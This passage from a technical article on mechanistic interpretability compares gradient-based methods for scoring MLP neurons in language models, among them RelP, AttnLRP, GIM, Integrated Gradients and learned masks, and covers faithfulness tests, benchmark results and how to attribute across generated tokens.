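BLEU can also miss serious faults. When half of a model's neurons and heads were switched off, its BLEU score fell only from 6.39 to 6.01, but its answer to a question about missing-person reports had nonsense in the middle, and it gave no answer to one about eating watermelon seeds. The method worked less well for translation. When Qwen2.5 7B translated German into English, its BLEU score fell from 48.68 to 28.15 with 20% switched off, and to 0.19 with 50% off.

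### Choosing a set of neurons

The simplest way to choose a set is to take the neurons with the highest scores. The sum of their scores then predicts their joint effect, and one more ablation, of the whole set, tests that prediction. For a head and an MLP, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) divides the size of the interaction by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. This ratio is $6/12 = 0.5$ for the two neurons in $f = ab$ and 0 for independent neurons. It is undefined for two redundant neurons whose separate effects are both zero.

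A researcher can also ablate the highest-scoring neurons, run the model and backpropagate again, then choose the next neurons from the new scores. In the compensation example, B has a score of zero until the researcher removes A. B then has an activation of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.7, so its score is 0.63. Choosing 6,400 neurons in batches of 100 takes 64 rounds, or about as much compute as 192 forward passes.

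Gong and colleagues tested a related idea on the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would get 0.5. AtP\* with GradDrop got 0.665 in the original model. Ranking heads by how much their AtP\* scores changed after removing the three main heads got 0.938. Their own method, which compares exact ablation effects before and after the removal, got 0.941. These tests used attention heads and relied on knowing which main heads to remove.

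Rescoring can still miss a pair of redundant neurons if both score zero, because the researcher then has no reason to remove either one. It also ignores interactions between neurons in the same batch, and an early choice of which neurons to remove can affect all the later choices.

A researcher can instead learn a *mask*. Each neuron gets a number $m_u$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the activation $a'_u + m_u(a_u - a'_u)$. An optimiser adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few neurons as possible. It computes each gradient with many other neurons partly or fully ablated, so the mask can account for interactions between neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares learned masks with gradient scores as ways of choosing components. Because the optimiser tries to keep few neurons, it may drop one of two redundant ones, so a neuron left out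 of the mask may still have contributed to the original run.

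## Altered gradient rules and how the methods compare in tests

Gradient scores go wrong mainly at the nonlinear steps between a neuron and the output. Some methods change how backpropagation treats those steps, which alters the values passed back to the neurons but leaves the model's activations and logits unchanged. These methods still need only one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules for their method, relevance patching, from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the value of the target and divides it among the activations in the last layer. It then divides each share among the activations in the layer before, and so on, with rules that mostly keep the total the same at every layer. The RelP score of a neuron is

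$$s_u = (a_u - a'_u)\,\rho_u,$$

where $\rho_u$ is the number that reaches the neuron when a program backpropagates from the target with the altered rules. With the ordinary rules, $\rho_u$ would be the gradient.

### Treating numbers as constants

During the backward pass, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisors, and one factor of each activation function as constants. For example, Swish is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ at its value from the forward pass.

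At an input of 1, Swish returns 0.73. Its slope there is 0.93, so input times gradient gives 0.93, which is too high. The altered rule holds $\sigma(z)$ constant, which makes the slope 0.73 and the product correct. At an input of −5, Swish returns −0.03, but input times gradient gives 0.13, which has the wrong sign. The altered rule again gives −0.03. It is always exact for a change from the actual input to zero, because $\sigma(z)$ is the average slope of Swish over that range.

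Normalisation causes a different problem. Scaling the whole residual vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the ordinary scores of the vector's parts add up to zero. In the earlier example with the vector $(3, 4)$, the logit was 0.849, but the part $(3, 0)$ scores 0.543 and the part $(0, 4)$ scores −0.543. If we hold the divisor constant, the scores are 0.849 and 0, which add up to the logit.

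But removing the part $(0, 4)$ raises the logit by 0.566, which RelP misses completely. Treating the divisor as constant therefore hides entropy neurons, as it does in direct logit attribution. For small output vectors, neither rule is clearly better. We saw a neuron whose removal raised a logit by about 0.5%, while the ordinary gradient predicted 1%. RelP predicts no change, so the two errors are about the same size.

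Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it measures how a neuron changes the information that a head copies, but not how the neuron changes where the head attends. In the earlier example of saturated attention, RelP therefore gives the neuron no credit for directing a head to "France", while the ordinary gradient gave it almost none.

The rules also do not fix some of the earlier errors. In the example where neuron A activates a later neuron B, RelP gives A a score of 8, the same as the ordinary gradient, although A's true effect is 5. RelP assigns the remaining −3 to the constant −1 inside B's ReLU, so the total is still correct.

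### The half rule

The model still contains products after these changes, because a gated neuron multiplies two factors. Suppose the factors are 2 and 3, so the activation is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The gradient is 3 with respect to the first factor and 2 with respect to the second, so their scores are $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, so the scores add up to 12, twice the activation.

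The *half rule* halves both gradients in the backward pass. Each factor then gets a score of 3, and the total is 6. In code, the product $pq$ becomes $\tfrac12 pq + \tfrac12[pq]$, where the brackets mark a constant. The value is the same, but only the first term passes back a gradient.

Arora and colleagues prove that a gated MLP needs the half rule for the scores to add up. Both factors depend on the same residual vector $x$. With $\sigma(z)$ held constant, their product grows with the square of $x$, so input times gradient gives twice the product's value, as in the earlier example of a gated neuron. Without the half rule, a route through one gated MLP therefore counts twice, and a route through three counts eight times.

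However, scores that add up correctly may not predict the effect of removing one neuron. Suppose ten earlier neurons each contribute 1 to both factors, so the product is $10 \times 10 = 100$. Removing one neuron leaves $9 \times 9 = 81$, a drop of 19. The ordinary gradient gives that neuron a score of 20, which is nearly right, while the half rule gives it 10 because it divides the full 100 equally among the ten neurons. The half rule would match the ablation effect if a single neuron supplied all of both factors.

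Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, also use the half rule but acknowledge that it oversimplifies. Dividing by two is too coarse when a single component contributes much more to one factor than to the other.

### Letting gradients through attention

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) keeps the gradient path through the attention weights that RelP removes. It leaves the softmax unchanged and applies the half rule to both the product of queries and keys, which determines where an attention head attends, and the product of attention weights and values, which determines what the head copies.

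Edin and colleagues' method, *GIM* (gradient interaction modifications), also changes the gradient of the softmax. *Matryoshka attribution* lists the rules of all three methods:

| Step in the model | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divisor constant | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Swish or GELU | One factor constant | One factor constant | Ordinary gradient |
| Product of queries and keys | No gradient | Half rule | Half rule |
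| Attention softmax | No gradient | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at a higher temperature |
| Product of attention weights and values | Weights constant | Half rule | Half rule |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half rule | Half rule | Half rule |

GIM changes the softmax because of what Edin and colleagues call *attention self-repair*. If a head attends to two positions that hold similar information, lowering the attention logit of one shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. Let $\ell_j$ be the attention logit for position $j$, $A_j$ the resulting weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the target with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the logit is

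$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \ell_j} = A_j \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If two positions hold the same information, $g_j - g_k$ is zero for that pair. If the remaining positions receive almost no attention, the other terms are small. The gradient is then close to zero, even though the head depends heavily on the two positions together.

GIM recomputes the softmax for the backward pass with every attention logit divided by a temperature of 2. This spreads the attention more evenly, so positions with different information get more weight in the sum. Suppose the attention logits are 5, 5 and 0, and full attention to each position would give a target of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and GIM changes them to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039 in the backward pass. If we set one or both of the large logits to zero, the estimates compare with the true effects as follows:

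| Change | True fall in the target | Ordinary gradient | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit set to zero | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| First two logits set to zero | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.095 |

GIM's estimate of the joint effect is closer, though still much too low, and GIM is worse at predicting the effect of changing one logit. Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate joint effects, and they note that the right method depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that any earlier change affects all the interacting attention logits.

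This assumption suits some neurons better than others. A neuron at the attending position changes the query and so can change all the head's attention logits at once, while a neuron at an earlier position directly changes only the logit for its own position.

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They also tested GIM on input tokens, removing its three changes one at a time. They measured how much Gemma 2 2B's output on yes-or-no questions worsened when they deleted the highest-scoring tokens. The full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the constant divisor, and 0.09 without the half rule. In some other models, the softmax change made the results worse. Much of GIM's advantage on this task therefore comes from rules it shares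 with RelP and AttnLRP.

### Is a changed gradient still an explanation of the model?

An ordinary gradient estimates how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly, which a researcher can check by making that change and rerunning the model. RelP's coefficient generally fails this check because it is the gradient of a *replacement model*, which produces the same output as the real model on the given input but responds differently when an activation changes. One can therefore object that RelP explains the replacement model instead of the real one.

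Arora and colleagues answer that they use the replacement model only to score neurons, and test the chosen neurons by intervening on the original model. An ablation is rarely a tiny change, so the ordinary gradient isn't the quantity we want either. A method that reliably finds the neurons that matter in the original model is useful even though its scores aren't derivatives.

This is good evidence for using RelP to choose neurons, but weaker evidence for the size of any individual score, because most of the tests ablate whole sets. The rules also need testing on tasks that weren't used to design them. Edin and colleagues developed the softmax change empirically, by looking for techniques that best approximated joint ablation, and they picked the temperature from results for one model on two datasets.

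Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores with the measured effects of interventions. They used eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, and 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the ordinary first-order score and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs, which is consistent with the fact that it leaves out the route through the attention weights.

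These figures are for whole components, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the coordinates of each output. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that RelP is accurate for single neurons. The ordinary score may also do better on single neurons than on whole components, since it works best for small changes, as Nanda argued.

### Two tests for a set of neurons

Most neuron-level tests ask whether the highest-scoring neurons account for a behaviour together. Let $m$ be the average target over a set of prompts, such as the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect verb. Write $m(\text{all})$ for its value in the ordinary model and $m(\text{none})$ for its value when the researcher ablates everything. The *faithfulness* of a set $C$ is

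$$\frac{m(C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})},$$

where $m(C)$ is the target when the researcher ablates everything outside the set. *Circuit completeness* uses the same formula, but ablates the set itself and leaves everything else intact. The best values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for circuit completeness. (This is unrelated to the completeness, or conservation, of Integrated Gradients scores.)

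Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the ordinary model and 0 with everything ablated. If keeping only the chosen neurons gives a difference of 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the chosen neurons gives 0.4, circuit completeness is 0.1.

A set of neurons can pass the faithfulness test but fail the completeness test. For example, a set with only one neuron of the redundant pair $\min(1, a+b)$ has a faithfulness of 1, which is perfect, but its circuit completeness is also 1, which is the worst result.

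### Subject–verb agreement in Llama

In earlier comparisons, neurons seemed much less efficient than the features of sparse autoencoders. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, found that about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to subjects, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues point out that these earlier comparisons used the coordinates of MLP outputs instead of the activations.

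They therefore tested both in Llama 3.1 8B, on four kinds of sentence that Marks and colleagues had used:

- "The parents", which the model should continue with "are"
- "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like"
- "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does"
- "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have"

Each prompt had a partner in which the next verb's subject had the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over 300 training pairs, took the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 other pairs. To ablate a unit, they replaced its activation with its average.

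They first used IG-activations. As mentioned earlier, this made the sets of MLP activations a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than sets of autoencoder features. RelP closed most of the remaining gap. With about 200 neurons, both faithfulness and circuit completeness were nearly perfect. RelP took one backward pass per example, while the Integrated Gradients scores took ten.

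A five-token prompt in this model has about 2.3 million neuron–position pairs, so 200 is less than 0.01% of them. But with mean ablation, the test measures only what distinguishes singular from plural, so these neurons don't account for everything the model needs to produce the verb. The 200 neurons were also the best on average over many sentences, and the most important ones for a particular sentence may differ.

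RelP again needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without the partner prompts, using a baseline of zero. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, sets of MLP activations were also much smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates.

The agreement tests compare RelP with Integrated Gradients, but not with the ordinary activation-times-gradient score. So they don't show how much the altered rules improve on an ordinary backward pass, which takes about as much computation. The two prompts in each pair also have almost the same wording, so attention heads probably attend to similar positions in both. This makes the test easier for a method that doesn't account for changes in attention.

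Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. They started with the top 1,000 neurons and found that about 100,000 connections preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. The scoring worked best when they blocked gradients through the MLPs between the two neurons, so that each score measured a more direct influence.

### The same task in Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a more detailed check on neurons chosen with RelP. The researchers studied agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M, using prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". They explicitly treated RelP's selections as hypotheses and tested them by intervening on the model.

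One set built for the fully trained Pythia-1B contains 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head carries the information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of those eight work against the correct form.

The researchers tested the set on 192 new pairs of prompts. Normally, the model gave the correct verb a log-probability 3.48 higher than the wrong verb. When they set the 18 neurons and the head to their average activations, this difference fell to 0.76, a drop of 78%. When they copied in the activations from the prompt with the opposite grammatical number, the difference became −2.29, meaning the wrong verb was now more likely. This shift from 3.48 to −2.29 is 83% of the change that replacing the whole prompt would cause.

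The set worked nearly as well on 80 examples from Wikipedia, where the corresponding figures were 73% and 82%. It therefore doesn't depend on the artificial sentences used to find it.

To build this set, the researchers combined the neurons RelP found with a few that other methods had identified, which gave them 21 candidates, and then removed three that made little difference. They don't claim the set is complete, since another attention head and neurons at the preposition carry some of the same information.

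### State capitals

Arora and colleagues next used RelP on 50 two-step questions they wrote for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used the sum of the five highest logits as the target and zero as the baseline, and kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the target.

For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons. Each had an automatically generated description of what it responds to, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found similar groups in another model in 2025, using features from a separately trained network.

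To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model output capitals of other states.

They also varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, from zero to twice its normal value, on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

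The experiment with this one neuron is good evidence that a high-scoring neuron can have a specific and consistent role. The six groups are less convincing as a full account of the answer, because they contain only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 partly for their descriptions. The target also increases when a neuron raises every logit equally, so some high scores may have little to do with Austin.

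### Larger components on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks and models. Its standard test uses attention heads, whole MLPs and the connections between them, all of which are much larger than neurons.

MIB ranks these components by score and measures faithfulness for sets of many sizes. CPR is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. A set that produces a larger logit difference than the full model has a faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

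Arora and colleagues report these CMD results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections: first-order score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Connections: RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Connections: IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
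| Connections: first-order score, mean baseline | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Connections: IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Components: IG-inputs | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Components: first-order score | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

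The gradient methods take their baseline from a second prompt, except where the table gives a mean baseline. The *information flow routes* method traces information through the attention heads.

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark, but its average of 0.08 equals that of the ordinary first-order score for connections. They also reported only the best version of RelP. The table therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the altered rules for large components, although RelP did better than either form of Integrated Gradients.

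How the methods compare depends on the measure. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on connections and found an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for IG-inputs and 0.93 for the ordinary first-order score. On CMD, GIM was about as good as IG-inputs. They suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, since CPR uses the signs of the scores and their CMD test ignored them. They didn't test GIM on individual MLP neurons.

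### Comparing gradients with learned masks

Most methods that learn a mask need a separate training run for each size of set. *Matryoshka attribution* instead trains one ranking for all sizes:

1. Give every neuron a score of zero.
2. Choose a pair of prompts and a random number $k$ of neurons to keep.
3. Add the same constant to every score and apply $\sigma$, choosing the constant so that the resulting weights add up to $k$.
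4. Run the model with each neuron's activation mixed between its values on the two prompts according to its weight.
5. Backpropagate from the target, adjust the scores, and return to step 2.

For example, if three neurons have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and $k$ is 1.5, the constant is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. Over many rounds, neurons that help preserve the behaviour move up the ranking.

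The method is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Its first adjustment is, on average, a version of the Integrated Gradients score that gives most weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average over all neurons. With simple gradient descent, later adjustments also use ordinary gradients, but the program computes them while other neurons are partly replaced, so the ranking reflects interactions between neurons.

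On MIB's secret test data, the method had an average CPR of 5.6 for connections, while the next-best entry had 1.95. This score doesn't mean that the chosen sets behave like the full model, because averaged over set sizes, they make the logit difference 5.6 times its normal size. Their average distance from a faithfulness of 1 must therefore be at least 4.6. The method had also trained its ranking to maximise the logit difference, which CPR rewards.

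*Matryoshka attribution* notes that faithfulness can far exceed 1, and adds a second measure, compactness. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the correct token still scores higher than the alternative, averaged over set sizes with more weight on small sets. The paper applied both measures to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and to larger components.

The new method had the highest CPR for every type of unit. Its compactness was better than that of Integrated Gradients for some types of unit and slightly worse for others. Training with small values of $k$ made it beat Integrated Gradients on compactness more often but lowered its CPR. Two older mask methods, each trained for a single set size, had high CPR but lower compactness than even the ordinary first-order score. Training them for many sizes helped, but they still did worse than the new method and took about 50 times as much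 computation.

The neuron tests include AttnLRP but not RelP or GIM, so they don't show whether a learned ranking would pick better neurons than the roughly 200 that RelP found for agreement. The methods also suit different questions. The learned ranking took 5,000 training steps and shows which neurons matter across a task, whereas RelP can score every neuron for one token of one text with a single backward pass.

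## Scoring neurons over several generated tokens with the text held fixed

A model ordinarily generates a 50-token answer in 50 forward passes, and a neuron can influence a token through its activation in any pass up to and including the one that produced that token. But once the answer exists, a researcher can recover all these activations from a single pass over the full text and backpropagate through it.

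### Replaying the answer in one pass

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 50. The researcher joins them, leaves off the answer's last token because there is no later token to explain, and runs the model on the remaining 149. The logits at position 100 produced the first token of the answer, those at position 101 the second, and those at position 149 the last. Researchers call this *teacher forcing* because the model receives a known text regardless of what it would have generated. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements in answers, uses such a pass because a graphics processor can process all the positions at once, while generation must proceed token by token.

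The replay works because attention never looks ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the model's output at position $i$ as a function of the first $i$ tokens alone:

$$\hat{y}_i = G_i(x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

Adding later tokens can't change any activation at position 120, so the activations there in the replay match those from the pass that first processed the token at that position.

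They match only up to rounding, because the order in which a program adds numbers can depend on how many positions it processes together. The differences are usually tiny if the tokens stay the same. But if the program generates the answer again, a tiny difference can change one token, and every token after it may then change too.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem of this kind in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, with Gemma 4 models that got stuck repeating themselves. They generated the answers with one program and needed another to compute gradients. Two of eight looping answers from the 31-billion-parameter model didn't loop in the second program, which suggests that it generated new answers instead of reusing the originals. Saving and replaying the original answer's token IDs avoids the problem. Saving only the text is less safe, because the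 same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

### The key–value cache

During ordinary generation, the program computes each position's keys and values once and saves them in a *key–value cache*, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. To update position 120, an attention head compares that position's query with the keys at positions 1 to 120 and uses the resulting weights to add up the values at those positions. The earlier keys and values can be reused because they don't change when the text grows. The program doesn't need to save the queries, since later positions don't use them.

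The cache doesn't contain the MLP activations either, so a researcher who didn't record them during generation has to replay the text. The gradient is another reason to replay it. A neuron at "France" can affect a token 30 positions later only by changing keys and values that later layers compute. Text-generation programs normally save these as plain numbers, without a record of how they were calculated, so backpropagation would stop at the cache and every neuron at an earlier position would get a score of zero. In the replay, the keys and values are part of one connected calculation, so the gradient can pass through them.

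Wu and colleagues tested how models perform when training blocks the gradient from each position's loss to earlier positions. In one artificial task, a two-layer transformer had to multiply each of ten earlier inputs by 10, take the sines, and add them up. The loss was 0.0074 with ordinary training and 1.26 with the gradients blocked, which is no better than always answering zero. On natural text, blocking the gradients did little harm to small models such as GPT-2 but harmed Pythia 2.8B more.

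The small effect on GPT-2 doesn't justify leaving out earlier positions when scoring its neurons. According to Wu and colleagues, what a small model computes to predict the next token mostly happens to be useful for later tokens too. Later passes still use it, even if training never rewarded the model for preparing it.

### One score for every neuron, position and token

Let $n$ be the number of prompt tokens and $y_t$ the target for generated token $t$, such as its log-probability. The score of neuron $u$ at position $p$ for that token is

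$$s_{u,p,t} = (a_{u,p}-a'_{u,p})\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_{u,p}}.$$

The model computes $y_t$ at position $n+t-1$, so the score is zero at any later position. Suppose the prompt is "Is Lyon the capital of France?" and the answer is "No, Paris". One neuron might have these scores, with a score of zero at all other positions:

| Neuron's position | Score for "No" | Score for the comma | Score for "Paris" |
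|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| "?" | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| "No" | – | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| "," | – | – | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

The model generated "Paris" in the pass that processed the comma. The neuron's activation in that pass contributed 0.1, while its activations in earlier passes contributed 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which sum to zero.

A neuron's activations in earlier passes can affect a later token only through attention in a later layer, so a last-layer neuron scores zero at every earlier position. The pass that produces the first generated token processes the whole prompt, so for that token it's more useful to separate the last position from the others than to separate one pass from another.

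Activations can change even when the text is held fixed. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how masking parts of a prompt changes the log-probability of an existing answer. The masking can also change the model's internal vectors at the answer's tokens. Similarly, ablating a neuron at "France" may alter activations at "No" and at the comma. To check a score, a researcher ablates the neuron, runs the model on the same tokens, and compares the log-probabilities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, recommends rescoring the original text this way and notes that generating a new answer tests something else, which the next section covers.

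With the text fixed, a neuron's activations at different positions don't influence one another. For example, the activation of a layer 10 neuron at "France" can't affect other positions until layer 11. Adding one neuron's scores over positions therefore doesn't count any route twice, and the total is a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the neuron throughout the text. The estimate can still be wrong if the neuron's activations interact in later layers. Adding the scores of neurons in different layers may count the same route more than once.

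The position of a high score can also mislead. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the input tokens of a model with one billion active parameters as it answered 120 questions. Of the attribution for each new token, 29% went to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. The question may have mattered more than its share suggests, because the earlier part of the answer may itself depend on the question.

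Nguyen gives the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". A neuron at "est" could likewise have a high score for "noir" because attention has brought it information from "black".

### The size of the table and the cost of computing it

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each position, so a 149-token replay has 68.4 million activations to score. Each activation can affect several generated tokens and needs a separate score for each. The first of the 50 generated tokens depends on 100 positions and the last on 149, which gives 6,225 pairs of position and generated token, or about 2.9 billion scores.

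A single backward pass is enough if the target is the sum of the targets for all 50 tokens. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so this pass gives

$$\sum_t s_{u,p,t}$$

for every neuron and position. In the example, it would give the row totals: 0.8 at "France", 0.1 at the question mark, −0.8 at "No" and 0.1 at the comma. It can't recover the separate scores for the three generated tokens.

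The full table takes one backward pass per generated token, but these can all share one forward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the summed target takes about as much as three forward passes and the full table about as much as 101. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which scores input tokens using second derivatives, reports the same roughly linear growth in compute with the number of target tokens. A researcher interested in one name or one sentence can avoid most of this compute by using only that part of the answer as the target.

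### Combining the scores

The neuron in the table has total scores of +1.2, −1.1 and +0.1 for the three generated tokens. Three common ways of combining them give very different results:

| Rule | Result | What it estimates | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | The effect on the whole answer's target | 1 |
| Mean magnitude | 0.8 | The typical size of the effect on a token | One per token |
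| Largest magnitude | 1.2 | The largest effect on any one token | One per token |

The sum is low because the neuron made "No" more likely and the comma less likely. A low sum is right for measuring whether the neuron supported the answer overall, but summing would be a poor way to find neurons that strongly affected individual words.

Such cancellation happens in practice. Captum, a software library from Meta AI, can score parts of a prompt separately for each part of an output. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and scored how much parts of the prompt contributed to the model listing golfing, hiking and cooking as his interests. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to −0.07, although the city clearly affected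 the list.

The result also depends on whether one takes magnitudes before or after adding the scores across positions. For "Paris", the neuron's scores at the four positions add up to 0.1, but their magnitudes add up to 1.3. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice affects a ranking. They scored connections between components in GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences with the right name. They then ranked the connections once by the sum of the magnitudes over all positions and once by the magnitude of the summed scores. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. When they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, the top 1% differed by only 3.9%.

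Adding magnitudes also has a drawback, because many small effects can outweigh one large one. Haklay and colleagues compared sums of magnitudes with the largest magnitude at any position, and the top 1% of connections differed by 17.5%, again far more than they did between subsets of the data. They recommend keeping positions separate where possible. If texts have different lengths, they first group tokens by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. These results are for connections, and the differences may be larger or smaller for neurons.

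A researcher can also report size and direction separately. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) does this for segments of a model's written reasoning, with one measure for the overall size of the attributions and another for how consistently they share a sign. For the neuron above, dividing the absolute value of the summed attributions by the sum of their absolute values gives $0.2/2.4 \approx 0.08$. A value of 1 would mean that all the attributions had the same sign.

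One answer may not be enough to produce a stable ranking of neurons, whichever rule a researcher uses. Lazaridis and colleagues scored the neurons behind repetition loops by summing activation times gradient over all positions. Their target was the log-probability of a token from the loop, so each answer took one forward and one backward pass. They compared the rankings from different looping answers to the same prompt. In Gemma 4 E4B, the rankings of neurons in the chosen layer had an average rank correlation of only 0.056, and the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by 9.7%. For the 31-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.122 and 20.5%.

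This overlap is low but well above chance. E4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 1%. Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to suggest candidates, which they then tested on complete answers.

Different rankings don't necessarily mean that the model produced each loop in a different way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for the connections that five Pythia models use to copy a sequence. The searches found different sets of connections, but the sets were largely interchangeable in tests. Each search removed connections one at a time, so it often kept one redundant connection and removed another. Gradient scoring doesn't discard redundant components this way, so redundancy may explain less of the variation in the neuron rankings.

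### Log-probabilities add up, but logits don't

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token itself. Miglani and colleagues use this sum as the default target for a chosen piece of text, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it to score input tokens. If a neuron's summed score is 0.2, we estimate that ablating it would multiply the probability of the whole answer by $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82.

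A sum of the chosen tokens' logits doesn't measure how probable the text is, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If a neuron adds 0.1 to every logit at each of 50 steps, it gets a summed score of 5 without changing any probability. Averaging has the same problem. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) scores prompt tokens by averaging their attributions to the chosen token's logit over all generation steps. A neuron score built the same way could favour neurons that raise all logits together.

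Logit differences avoid this, and their sum has an interpretation, though a narrower one. Each difference compares the chosen token with one alternative after the same preceding text, so the sum is the logarithm of a product of probability ratios. That product isn't the ratio between the probabilities of two complete answers, because if the model had chosen the first alternative, it would have computed the second token's probabilities from a different text.

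The main drawback of log-probabilities is that tokens the model was nearly certain of add little to a neuron's score. Suppose 45 of the 50 tokens had a probability of 99% and five had a probability of 50%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the chosen token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.01 for each of the 45 tokens and 0.5 for each of the five. If a neuron adds the same small amount to the chosen logit at every step, about 85% of its summed score comes from the five uncertain tokens. This is reasonable when we want to know why the model gave one answer instead of another, since the answer could most easily have changed at those five tokens. It's less suitable for finding the neurons that made the model nearly certain of the other 45.

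### Words with several tokens, and long answers

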